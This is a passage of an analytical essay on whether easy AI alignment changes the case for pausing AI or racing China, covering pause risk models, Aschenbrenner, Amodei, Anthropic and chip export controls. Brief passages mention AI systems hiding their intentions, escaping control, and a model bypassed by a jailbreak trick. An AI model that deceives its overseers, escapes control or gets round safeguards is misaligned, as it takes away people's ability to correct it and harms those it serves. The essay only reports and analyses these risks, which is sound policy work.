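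In these models, a pause reduces risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a given system in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower progress adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so the total falls only if safety research improves enough in the meantime.

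Gan's calibration assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. One policy puts all computing power into safety research at first, then follows the original development path while giving safety research any computing power left over. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, but customers lose about 13 percent of the value of five years' AI services. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would reject the 75 percent figure, and therefore most of the estimated benefit.

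### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, while a year's delay would set their progress back by only a year. In the worked example, the delay that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points was not worthwhile. It would be if a catastrophe destroyed more than 30 billion lives. Reaching that total means counting 22 billion future people in addition to those alive today, which is fewer than three more generations of today's size.

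*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) goes further and counts only whether humanity survives. Waiting leaves people exposed to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence could help prevent. Developers should therefore wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, they should launch once the AI risk is down to about 1 percent.

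The next table compares the best delays under these approaches, all with safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| What counts | AI risk starts at 10% | AI risk starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive (Bostrom) | launch now | launch now |
| Lives of people now alive (the worked example) | 10 years | launch now |
| Survival of humanity, other risks 0.1% a year | 22 years | 7 months |
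| Survival of humanity, other risks 0.01% a year | 44 years | 22 years |

For someone who cares mainly about the long future, easy alignment doesn't settle whether to pause. A 1 percent risk can justify a wait of seven months or 22 years, depending on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence, which nobody knows precisely.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. That ignores other causes of extinction during the delay. If they carried a risk of 0.1 percent a year, they would cancel the gain in about a decade. The argument also assumes that twice as many galaxies are twice as good, that living people are replaceable, that delay would not change how much we would value the civilisation that comes later, and that distant benefits count as much as present ones. In *The possibility of an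 indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) finds none of these assumptions overwhelmingly convincing.

Leaving out future people is also hard to defend. One critic of Bostrom's paper imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Most people would call this a catastrophe, but Bostrom's model gives it no weight. Even modest concern for future people changes his results. The reader who corrected his table supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. At 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait then grows from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect about 1,000 years of life.

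Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that the model also leaves out consent. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he calls for a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom replied to critics that he was working out the implications of one moral view without endorsing it, and that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations.

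### A jump when the pause ends

The rule assumes that a pause works as intended. In 2023, after a public call for a six-month halt, sceptics argued that an actual halt would backfire.

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, pointed out that most pause proposals would stop the training of stronger models but not the improvement of chips. Computing power per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a ten-year pause would leave developers with 16 times as much computing power for the same money. Because of this "hardware overhang", AI could improve very suddenly when the pause ended, leaving little time to find and correct mistakes.

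A two-year pause would give less than one doubling at that rate. But companies are also buying more chips, and Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months, which would make it 16 times as large after two years. This growth need not cause a jump in capabilities after the pause, because a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. A regulator would have to limit how much computing power goes into stronger models after the pause. Belrose doubted that real politics would produce such a careful schedule.

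Growing computing power also makes an agreement easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together when one is six months behind. If the weaker country cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, but if it cheated after two years, it would need less than six. In the main example, the agreement holds for about 19 months, until the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the benefit of the pause. Easy alignment would shorten that period because the pause would be worth less to both countries.

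Belrose thought that nearly all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from sudden jumps in AI capabilities. If alignment is easy even for superintelligence, that reason for fearing a jump disappears. A jump could still give one group enormous power, and it would leave everyone else less time to prepare defences.

### Development in less careful places

A pause in a few Western countries could send researchers and investment elsewhere. Belrose expected the least cautious people to go first, perhaps by working remotely for foreign companies without leaving home. Illegal projects at home could rent computers abroad.

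Advocates of a long pause mostly agree that a partial one would fail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Belrose thought this was unlikely, and feared that the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

If alignment were cheap and reliable, careless developers would be less likely to lose control of their systems. Misuse would still be a risk, because a developer that ignores safety rules may not screen its customers carefully either. This objection to pausing therefore shifts from loss of control to misuse more than it weakens, and a rival that keeps building during a pause still gains ground.

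### Safety research on weaker models

Belrose also argued that researchers would learn little about later systems during a pause, because they would be confined to studying GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well. She wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and that much of its theoretical work turned out to be useless.

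The strength of this argument depends on when the pause comes. A halt in 2023 would have kept researchers from studying models from which they have since learned a great deal, while a halt today would leave them with systems that can do some of the research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that the most important time to pause is just before training a model that could make humans obsolete. The blog still favoured starting to slow down immediately, whereas in Bostrom's model it is often better to hurry until that point.

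Someone who thinks the methods for aligning superintelligence are already within reach can't consistently treat damage to alignment research as a strong reason against a pause. Belrose could consistently hold that alignment was going well and that a pause would harm it, because she thought the progress came from constant practice on new models. Even if alignment is easy, stronger models might still be useful for studying misuse.

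### A pause that never ends

Some technology bans end quickly, as when scientists halted certain genetic experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them, but others become law. Barnett's clearest example is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. In 2023, he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

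He gave two reasons why a temporary AI pause might continue. Nobody could prove that a new system was safe, because it might be hiding its intentions. And the longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump people would expect when it ended, so they would keep putting off the end. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

A long pause would also become harder to enforce. As chips and methods improved, smaller groups could afford to train dangerous systems, and governments would have to watch more and more people. Barnett thought maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

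One reply is to tie the pause to something that will end it. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) describes a proposal to stop only until a government has set up a regulator. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

Easy alignment includes being able to check that a system is aligned, so it would remove Barnett's first reason. A pause that ended when developers passed such a check would be short. But people who want to protect their jobs or who dislike change could still fight to extend it, and a longer pause would do more harm.

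Suppose, in the worked example, that a one-year pause has a 10 percent chance of lasting 20 years instead, and that safety work keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The expected number of lives lost to the pause rises from 30 million to 87 million. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the expected number of lives saved rises from 80 million to about 142 million, so the pause is still worthwhile. If the risk starts at 1 percent, the number saved rises only from 8 million to 14 million, and the expected net loss grows from 22 million lives to 73 million.

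## The argument for a democratic lead

A country far enough ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while without their agreement. This is one reason people give for wanting the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI. They also do not want an authoritarian government to control the most powerful technology in history. If alignment is easy, the leading country has less need to slow down, but it matters more whom the AI obeys.

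### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, made a much-discussed case for a lead in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. Most of it is in two chapters, *Superalignment* and *The Free World Must Prevail*. It comes down to five claims:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever leads in it decisive military power.
2. China can compete for that lead.
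3. An authoritarian victory would be terrible and perhaps permanent.
4. Superalignment is unsolved but solvable.
5. A lead of some months or years would supply the time to solve it.

He concludes that the United States and its allies must get well ahead and use part of their lead to make superintelligence safe.

Aschenbrenner illustrates decisive military power with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated an Iraqi army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects billions of AI researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks the leading country could disarm a nuclear power by locating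 its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and building enough interceptors to stop the rest.

Other researchers doubt this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Some analysts think spies would soon copy any advantage, and new weapons still have to be procured and manufactured.

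In 2024, Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American companies. Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. Huawei's AI chips already delivered between a third and a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, and he thought a determined government could afford the extra expense. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American labs had the best algorithms, but he thought their security was so weak that Chinese spies could easily steal them.

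Aschenbrenner fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators can lose power because they depend on soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or join a revolt. Obedient robots would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. He says he prefers democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a world that can still experiment and correct its mistakes.

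On superalignment, he starts from the main method of the time, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like. This fails once the raters cannot judge the work. For instance, nobody could tell whether a million lines of code in a language the model had invented contained a security hole. He expects a mixture of methods to work for slightly superhuman systems. In one, a second AI points out suspicious lines to the human checker. In another, developers train a model to be honest on easy questions and hope the honesty carries over to hard ones. Once aligned, the slightly superhuman systems would do the research needed to align their successors.

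The speed of AI progress frightens him more than the technical problem. Once AI does most AI research, systems could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Developers might need to stop for six months partway through, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. Either choice uses up part of a lead. If progress is proportional to computing power, a developer that spends half its computing power on alignment for a year loses six months to a rival at full speed. A country could lose those six months and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months.

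The argument also assumes that no treaty could provide the same time. Aschenbrenner says arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. If a few months' head start on superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheated on an AI treaty would gain everything. But if he is wrong that such a lead would be decisive, losing the race is less frightening and a treaty is easier to keep.

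In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, since export controls have been looser than Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach also thinks research on deceptive AI has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety, although later results from Leike's team at Anthropic support that optimism.

### Changing the assumption about alignment

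How much a lead helps with safety depends on how many months developers must add to their fastest possible schedule to make superintelligence safe. The table compares a short lead with a long one.

| Extra months needed | 2-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | enough | enough |
| 6 | 4 months short | 18 months to spare |
| 120 | 118 months short | 96 months short |

The longer lead improves safety only if alignment work takes between two and 24 months. If it takes ten years, neither lead is enough, and the winner of the race builds an AI it cannot control. If alignment is so easy that it takes no extra time, it doesn't require a lead.

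The other reason for a lead, keeping the power out of authoritarian hands, does not weaken in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that aligned superintelligence under democratic control is worth 100 and a loss of control is worth 0. If alignment is hard, democracies with a long lead have an 80 percent chance of aligning superintelligence, and an authoritarian government that beats them in a close race has a 40 percent chance. Either side is certain to succeed if alignment is easy and certain to fail if it is impossible. The next table gives the difference in value between a democratic victory and an authoritarian one.

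| Value of aligned superintelligence under authoritarian control | Alignment impossible | Alignment hard | Alignment easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 30 | 0 | 68 | 70 |
| 60 | 0 | 56 | 40 |
| 90 | 0 | 44 | 10 |

Easy alignment raises the importance of winning from 80 to 100 for someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would be as bad as a loss of control, but lowers it from 44 to 10 for someone who thinks it would be only slightly worse than a democratic victory. The importance stays the same if authoritarian control is worth about 33, on a scale where loss of control is 0 and a democratic victory is 100. When alignment is hard, even people who disagree about China can agree that the more careful side should win, but easy alignment removes that reason for agreement.

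Easy alignment also makes permanent dictatorship more plausible. Aschenbrenner's fear of obedient robot police depends on alignment working, at least for the dictator. An elected leader who wanted to stay in office could rely on the same obedience.

Aschenbrenner would probably still want a lead if alignment turned out to be easy. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk", and adds in a footnote that he worries more about new weapons of mass destruction and destructive wars. He also says he campaigned against an AI pause. A leading country could use its extra months to develop defences against engineered diseases, and its power to keep the most dangerous technology from spreading. Once victory was certain, he would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on dangerous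 technology.

### Amodei's alliance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and the machines that make them. It would combine military superiority (the stick) with a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. According to the commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he also wants to use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help democratise them.

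Aschenbrenner's deal would leave the Chinese Communist Party in charge at home, while Amodei's strategy aims to spread democracy. This difference matters for how China is likely to respond, because a government can more easily accept second place if it expects to stay in power.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), gives a fuller account of the danger. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. If one country's military controlled them, that country would outmatch all others in every field. Nuclear weapons might not deter it, because its AI could find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over another country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, so that a nuclear response never made sense at any single moment. Other countries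 would need AI of similar strength to defend themselves. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country might keep extending its lead.

Amodei also argues that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". The basic recipe is simple, so if one company stops, others will do the same work nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. He does support a slight slowdown, and later called for more. Denying China chips would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build AI more carefully. He thinks the buffer could last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

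Amodei's case against an agreement with China is weaker than his case for a buffer. He believes that dictatorships might cooperate against bioweapons because they do not want massive terrorist attacks either. They also do not want to lose control of their AI, so the same reasoning gives some hope of an agreement on that danger. But a government gives up little by restricting help with bioweapons, while halting AI means giving up a great deal of wealth and military power. If alignment is easy, a government has almost no reason to make that sacrifice, and Amodei's pessimism about a halt is much easier to defend.

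Neither writer can count on a national lead being used for safety. An American company may be two years ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, and that competitor will set its pace. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in the democracies, along with industry standards. Without such a framework, any company that slowed down to work on safety could lose its lead over domestic competitors, even if the country stayed ahead.

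### Anthropic's two scenarios

Amodei's company turned the argument into a forecast in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026). In the good scenario, the American government has stopped chip smuggling, blocked Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies use that time to set rules for AI and fix weaknesses in their computer systems.

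In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more from them because its economy and armed forces adopt AI faster. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI around the world. The Chinese Communist Party automates repression at home, and other autocrats can buy the tools. Anthropic therefore thinks countries compete on adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability while AI changes the economy, as well as on the intelligence of their models.

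Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic doesn't expect the race to end with one side winning for good. This weakens the case for extreme haste. If the race continues indefinitely, a country that loses a few months to safety work can make up the time later, unless the leader's AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up.

Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by an American government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs have also often released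 open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

Most of this evidence concerns misuse, which easy alignment would not prevent. Nor would it resolve Anthropic's concerns about repression and military power, so it would barely weaken the *2028* argument. But Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, which would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips and less opportunity to copy its models. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest too. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

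### Washington's aim of winning

American officials have adopted the goal of a lead more readily than the plan for using it. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration wants to remove what it considers unnecessary regulatory barriers, as Rendall and colleagues report. According to The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), the administration was more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and cared more about keeping American technology dominant worldwide.

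Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators to make America's AI lead over China as large as possible. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the government could control. His recommendations focus on keeping China behind.

A policy of winning that leaves out the safety work loses little if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it gives up one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a lead. A government unwilling to use any of its lead for safety work gets no more safety from a two-year lead than from a two-month one.

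### A race that both sides lose

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, attacked Amodei's strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He calls the contest to build AGI a suicide race. He argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose everything whichever one built it first, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also complains that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views.

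Tegmark instead proposes developing "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals such as curing diseases or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI could not go ahead until its developers gave numerical safety guarantees, much as the operator of a nuclear reactor must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would then have good reason to coordinate their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

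Advocates of a democratic lead can reply that this objection depends on alignment being hard. If developers could show they controlled AGI, it would count as tool AI and Tegmark's rule would allow it. His standards would still slow anyone who could not prove their system was safe, but they would not stop a country from building aligned superintelligence and using it to dominate others.

A reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the disagreement is over which disaster is more likely. The reader guessed that Amodei puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those estimates may choose to race even while taking loss of control seriously. Tegmark thinks loss of control is by far the more likely outcome. Easy alignment would lower his estimate of that risk, but would not by itself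 show that the estimate for authoritarianism was right.

Tegmark also argues that any company claiming to have a secret plan for alignment must be lying. A company with such a plan should publish it, because if a rival won the race, the company would be much safer if that rival could control its AI. By the same reasoning, a leading country should give its alignment methods to China. But those methods could also give a dictator the obedient police that Aschenbrenner fears, so sharing them may strengthen the Party, while withholding them raises the risk that a Chinese system escapes control. If alignment is very easy, this dilemma mostly disappears, because Chinese researchers will find the methods themselves.

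### Whether the race creates itself

Tegmark thinks an American race to AGI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that a race could end in defeat, start a war or cause humanity to lose control of AI, and that America might provoke one by acting as though it had already begun. In the stag hunt described earlier, each country does best by matching its rival, so one country's mistaken belief that the other is racing can lead both to race.

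Aschenbrenner's argument is especially likely to push China to race, because a Chinese official could repeat much of it with the countries reversed. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power and America is ahead, China has an urgent reason to catch up. Amodei strengthens that reason by considering the idea that people may be unable to accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists.

Supporters of a lead answer that China will compete whatever Americans say. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to take notice when AI began to automate software engineering and companies started building trillion-dollar computing clusters. Anthropic points out that China began its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the United States restricted exports. China's ambitions in AI also predate the current models, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces the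 country's present policies to a 2017 plan to become a global leader in AI by 2030.

These facts show that China wants a strong AI industry, but not that it would have raced to superintelligence without provocation. A lead also does not require every provocative measure. Better security at American labs protects their models without threatening anyone, while talk of disarming China or ending its system of government gives Chinese leaders a reason to take risks.

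Easy alignment makes such provocations more dangerous, because the two governments no longer share a fear of losing control that might hold them back.

### Autocracy at home and danger abroad

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026) objects that Amodei judges China by its repression at home, an internal matter, when other countries should ask whether it is aggressive. On that measure, the article considers the United States the greater danger, citing US invasions, attempts to overthrow governments and Trump's threat to seize Greenland. It adds that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive preparations look to the other like preparations for attack. It also says that "entente", his first name for the alliance, recalls the rival blocs that turned a local conflict into the First World War.

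The magazine is right that repression at home does not prove aggression abroad. But China has faced an American military that it could not easily defeat, and superintelligence might remove that constraint, so China's past restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Party's intentions, but points to its designs on Taiwan and its treatment of Hong Kong and the Uyghurs as reasons not to trust it with such power. Critics can apply the same reasoning to America, which has often used force abroad even without a decisive advantage. The strongest reason to prefer a democracy may be that voters and courts can still restrain or replace its leaders, but that reason fails if the leaders use AI to escape those checks.

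Permanent dictatorship in China would also be an enormous harm even if it never spread, because more than a billion people live there. A democratic lead would not necessarily prevent it. Amodei acknowledges that the world could settle into separate spheres, with each power safe from the others and free to repress its own people. Aschenbrenner would formally accept that outcome for China by promising not to interfere. Under his plan, a lead would protect people outside China from the Party much more than people inside it.

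### Whether China is racing

In 2025, The Wire China reported that China did not appear to be racing to AGI and put long-term development first. Its main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread the technology through the whole economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that Chinese companies compete hard in other ways and talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. The four largest American cloud companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, reported that cash-strapped local governments in China were joining the AI Plus campaign while many AI companies there struggled to make a profit.

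The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposite, that Beijing is pursuing AGI and wide adoption together. In its account, the state builds computing centres and funds research, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chhabra cites an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping admitted gaps in basic theory and key technologies and urged the Party to "firmly seize the initiative in AI".

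None of this is strong evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Wu runs a company that profits from excitement about AI, and Brookings treats him and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions. Xi's speech is also consistent with wanting only better factories and hospitals. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

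China's shortage of chips also makes its behaviour hard to interpret. Executives at its leading labs say the shortage holds them back, and a country that cannot buy enough computing power to race will look much like one that does not want to. The distinction matters for export controls, since relaxing them would be safer if China did not want to race than if it only lacked the chips. But either way, the United States can give up some of its lead to work on safety now.

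That could change quickly. Aschenbrenner compares China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. How much time America can safely spend therefore depends more on how fast China could catch up after changing its mind than on what it wants today.

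## Whether a national lead can be won and kept

People usually measure America's lead over China in months, as the time Chinese developers take to match the best American models, but it can also be measured as a ratio of computing power. The two measures can change separately. If a spy copied the best American model, the lead in months could disappear overnight, but China would have no more chips than before.

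### Measuring the gap

In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs led by six to nine months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the lead at a few months. Both estimates are well below the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028.

Such a figure usually comes from finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the time between their releases. For instance, Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security* that DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and came out a little over four months later. The result depends on which abilities the tests cover, and it leaves out models that companies haven't released. In April 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead",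 according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. That need not contradict Wang, since two models built six months apart can score almost the same on a test that is easy for both.

Computing power is easier to count because chips are physical objects. The research group Epoch AI used customs records and figures on Chinese production to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the computing power is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Wang also gives seven to one, and Parrack gives nine to one.

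Epoch AI has also studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to find the number and size of the cooling units. From these they worked out how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of them were running. Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales figures, assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to use.

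Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a standard Nvidia chip, so the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at the top of the range, Colossus 2 would be eight times as large. The report projects that the Horinger site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

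### What computing power buys

A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. Its research speeds up less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the chips would double the speed.

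On those figures, the American lab could keep pace with the Chinese lab by using about 29 percent of its own computing power, and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much computing power as its rival, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast as the rival, and its lead would grow. Parrack therefore thinks America can slow down without losing its lead. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces.

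But an advantage in chips does not keep a follower from reaching any particular capability for long. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A lab with 3.5 times less computing power could therefore match the leader's current model in about 14 months without buying more chips. The observed gap is shorter, partly because followers do buy more chips and probably also partly because of copying.

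### Copying models and ideas

The cheapest way to copy a model is distillation, or training on its outputs. Egan writes that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how to build R1, obtained through either distillation or informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Companies can ban distillation in their terms of service, close suspicious accounts and hide the reasoning behind a model's answers. It is hard to tell how well these measures work, because a company sees only the copiers it catches. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but DeepSeek still matched the model within months. A company could protect its strongest model better by not selling access to it, but it would lose the revenue. A lab that relies only on distillation is unlikely to overtake the lab whose models it copies.

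Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would be even faster, and would also give the thief models that the company had never released. Labs can defend against this by storing the weights on isolated systems and giving few people access. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal the weights or the methods behind them. Nobody has shown that a commercial lab can keep its weights from a determined state, and Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, thinks the leading labs are not on course to do so and would probably need help.

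A single theft would erase a lead only temporarily if the leading country's labs work faster. Suppose China stole America's best model, bringing the two countries' labs level. If the American lab then worked 1.9 times as fast, after a year it would be ahead by nearly 11 months of research at China's pace. China would have to keep stealing models to stay level, and it would have fewer chips to run them on. A single theft matters most if it comes just before a decisive moment.

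Published research spreads more slowly than stolen weights, but it is the hardest of these channels to close. Open-weight models let anyone copy a design directly. Labs can publish less and forbid staff to discuss their methods, but a useful idea may be short enough to explain in one conversation, and staff who change jobs take it with them. Wang points out that many Chinese researchers move to American labs for the pay and computing power, and strict rules about who may know what could also drive some of them home.

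### Controlling chips

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas because only a few companies can make the best chips. Until recently, a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's chips could rent them in a third country. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop such rentals.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent the use of remote computing to get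 around existing limits on shipments.

It is too early to know whether the rule works. A Chinese customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot enforce its policies unless data centres have to check who their customers are. Enforcement has also been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department waited months to put the firm on a trade blacklist, and did so on 23 November only after a scandal over it became public.

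Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Some of the smuggled chips appear to have come through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from there in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The new licence requirement for Malaysia is meant to help close this route.

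Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in January 2026 the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million H200s would more than double that total.

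The best evidence that export controls work is the state of China's chip industry. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and identify the controls as the main limit on Huawei's growth. One of the scarcest parts is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied, the figure would be about 11 percent.

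Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others object that tighter controls push China to build a chip industry that no longer depends on America. Rhodium Group has estimated America's lead in computing power in 2030 under two policies. In one, Chinese firms can rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the other, the American government enforces strict limits on sales and rentals and curbs smuggling. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

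| Policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
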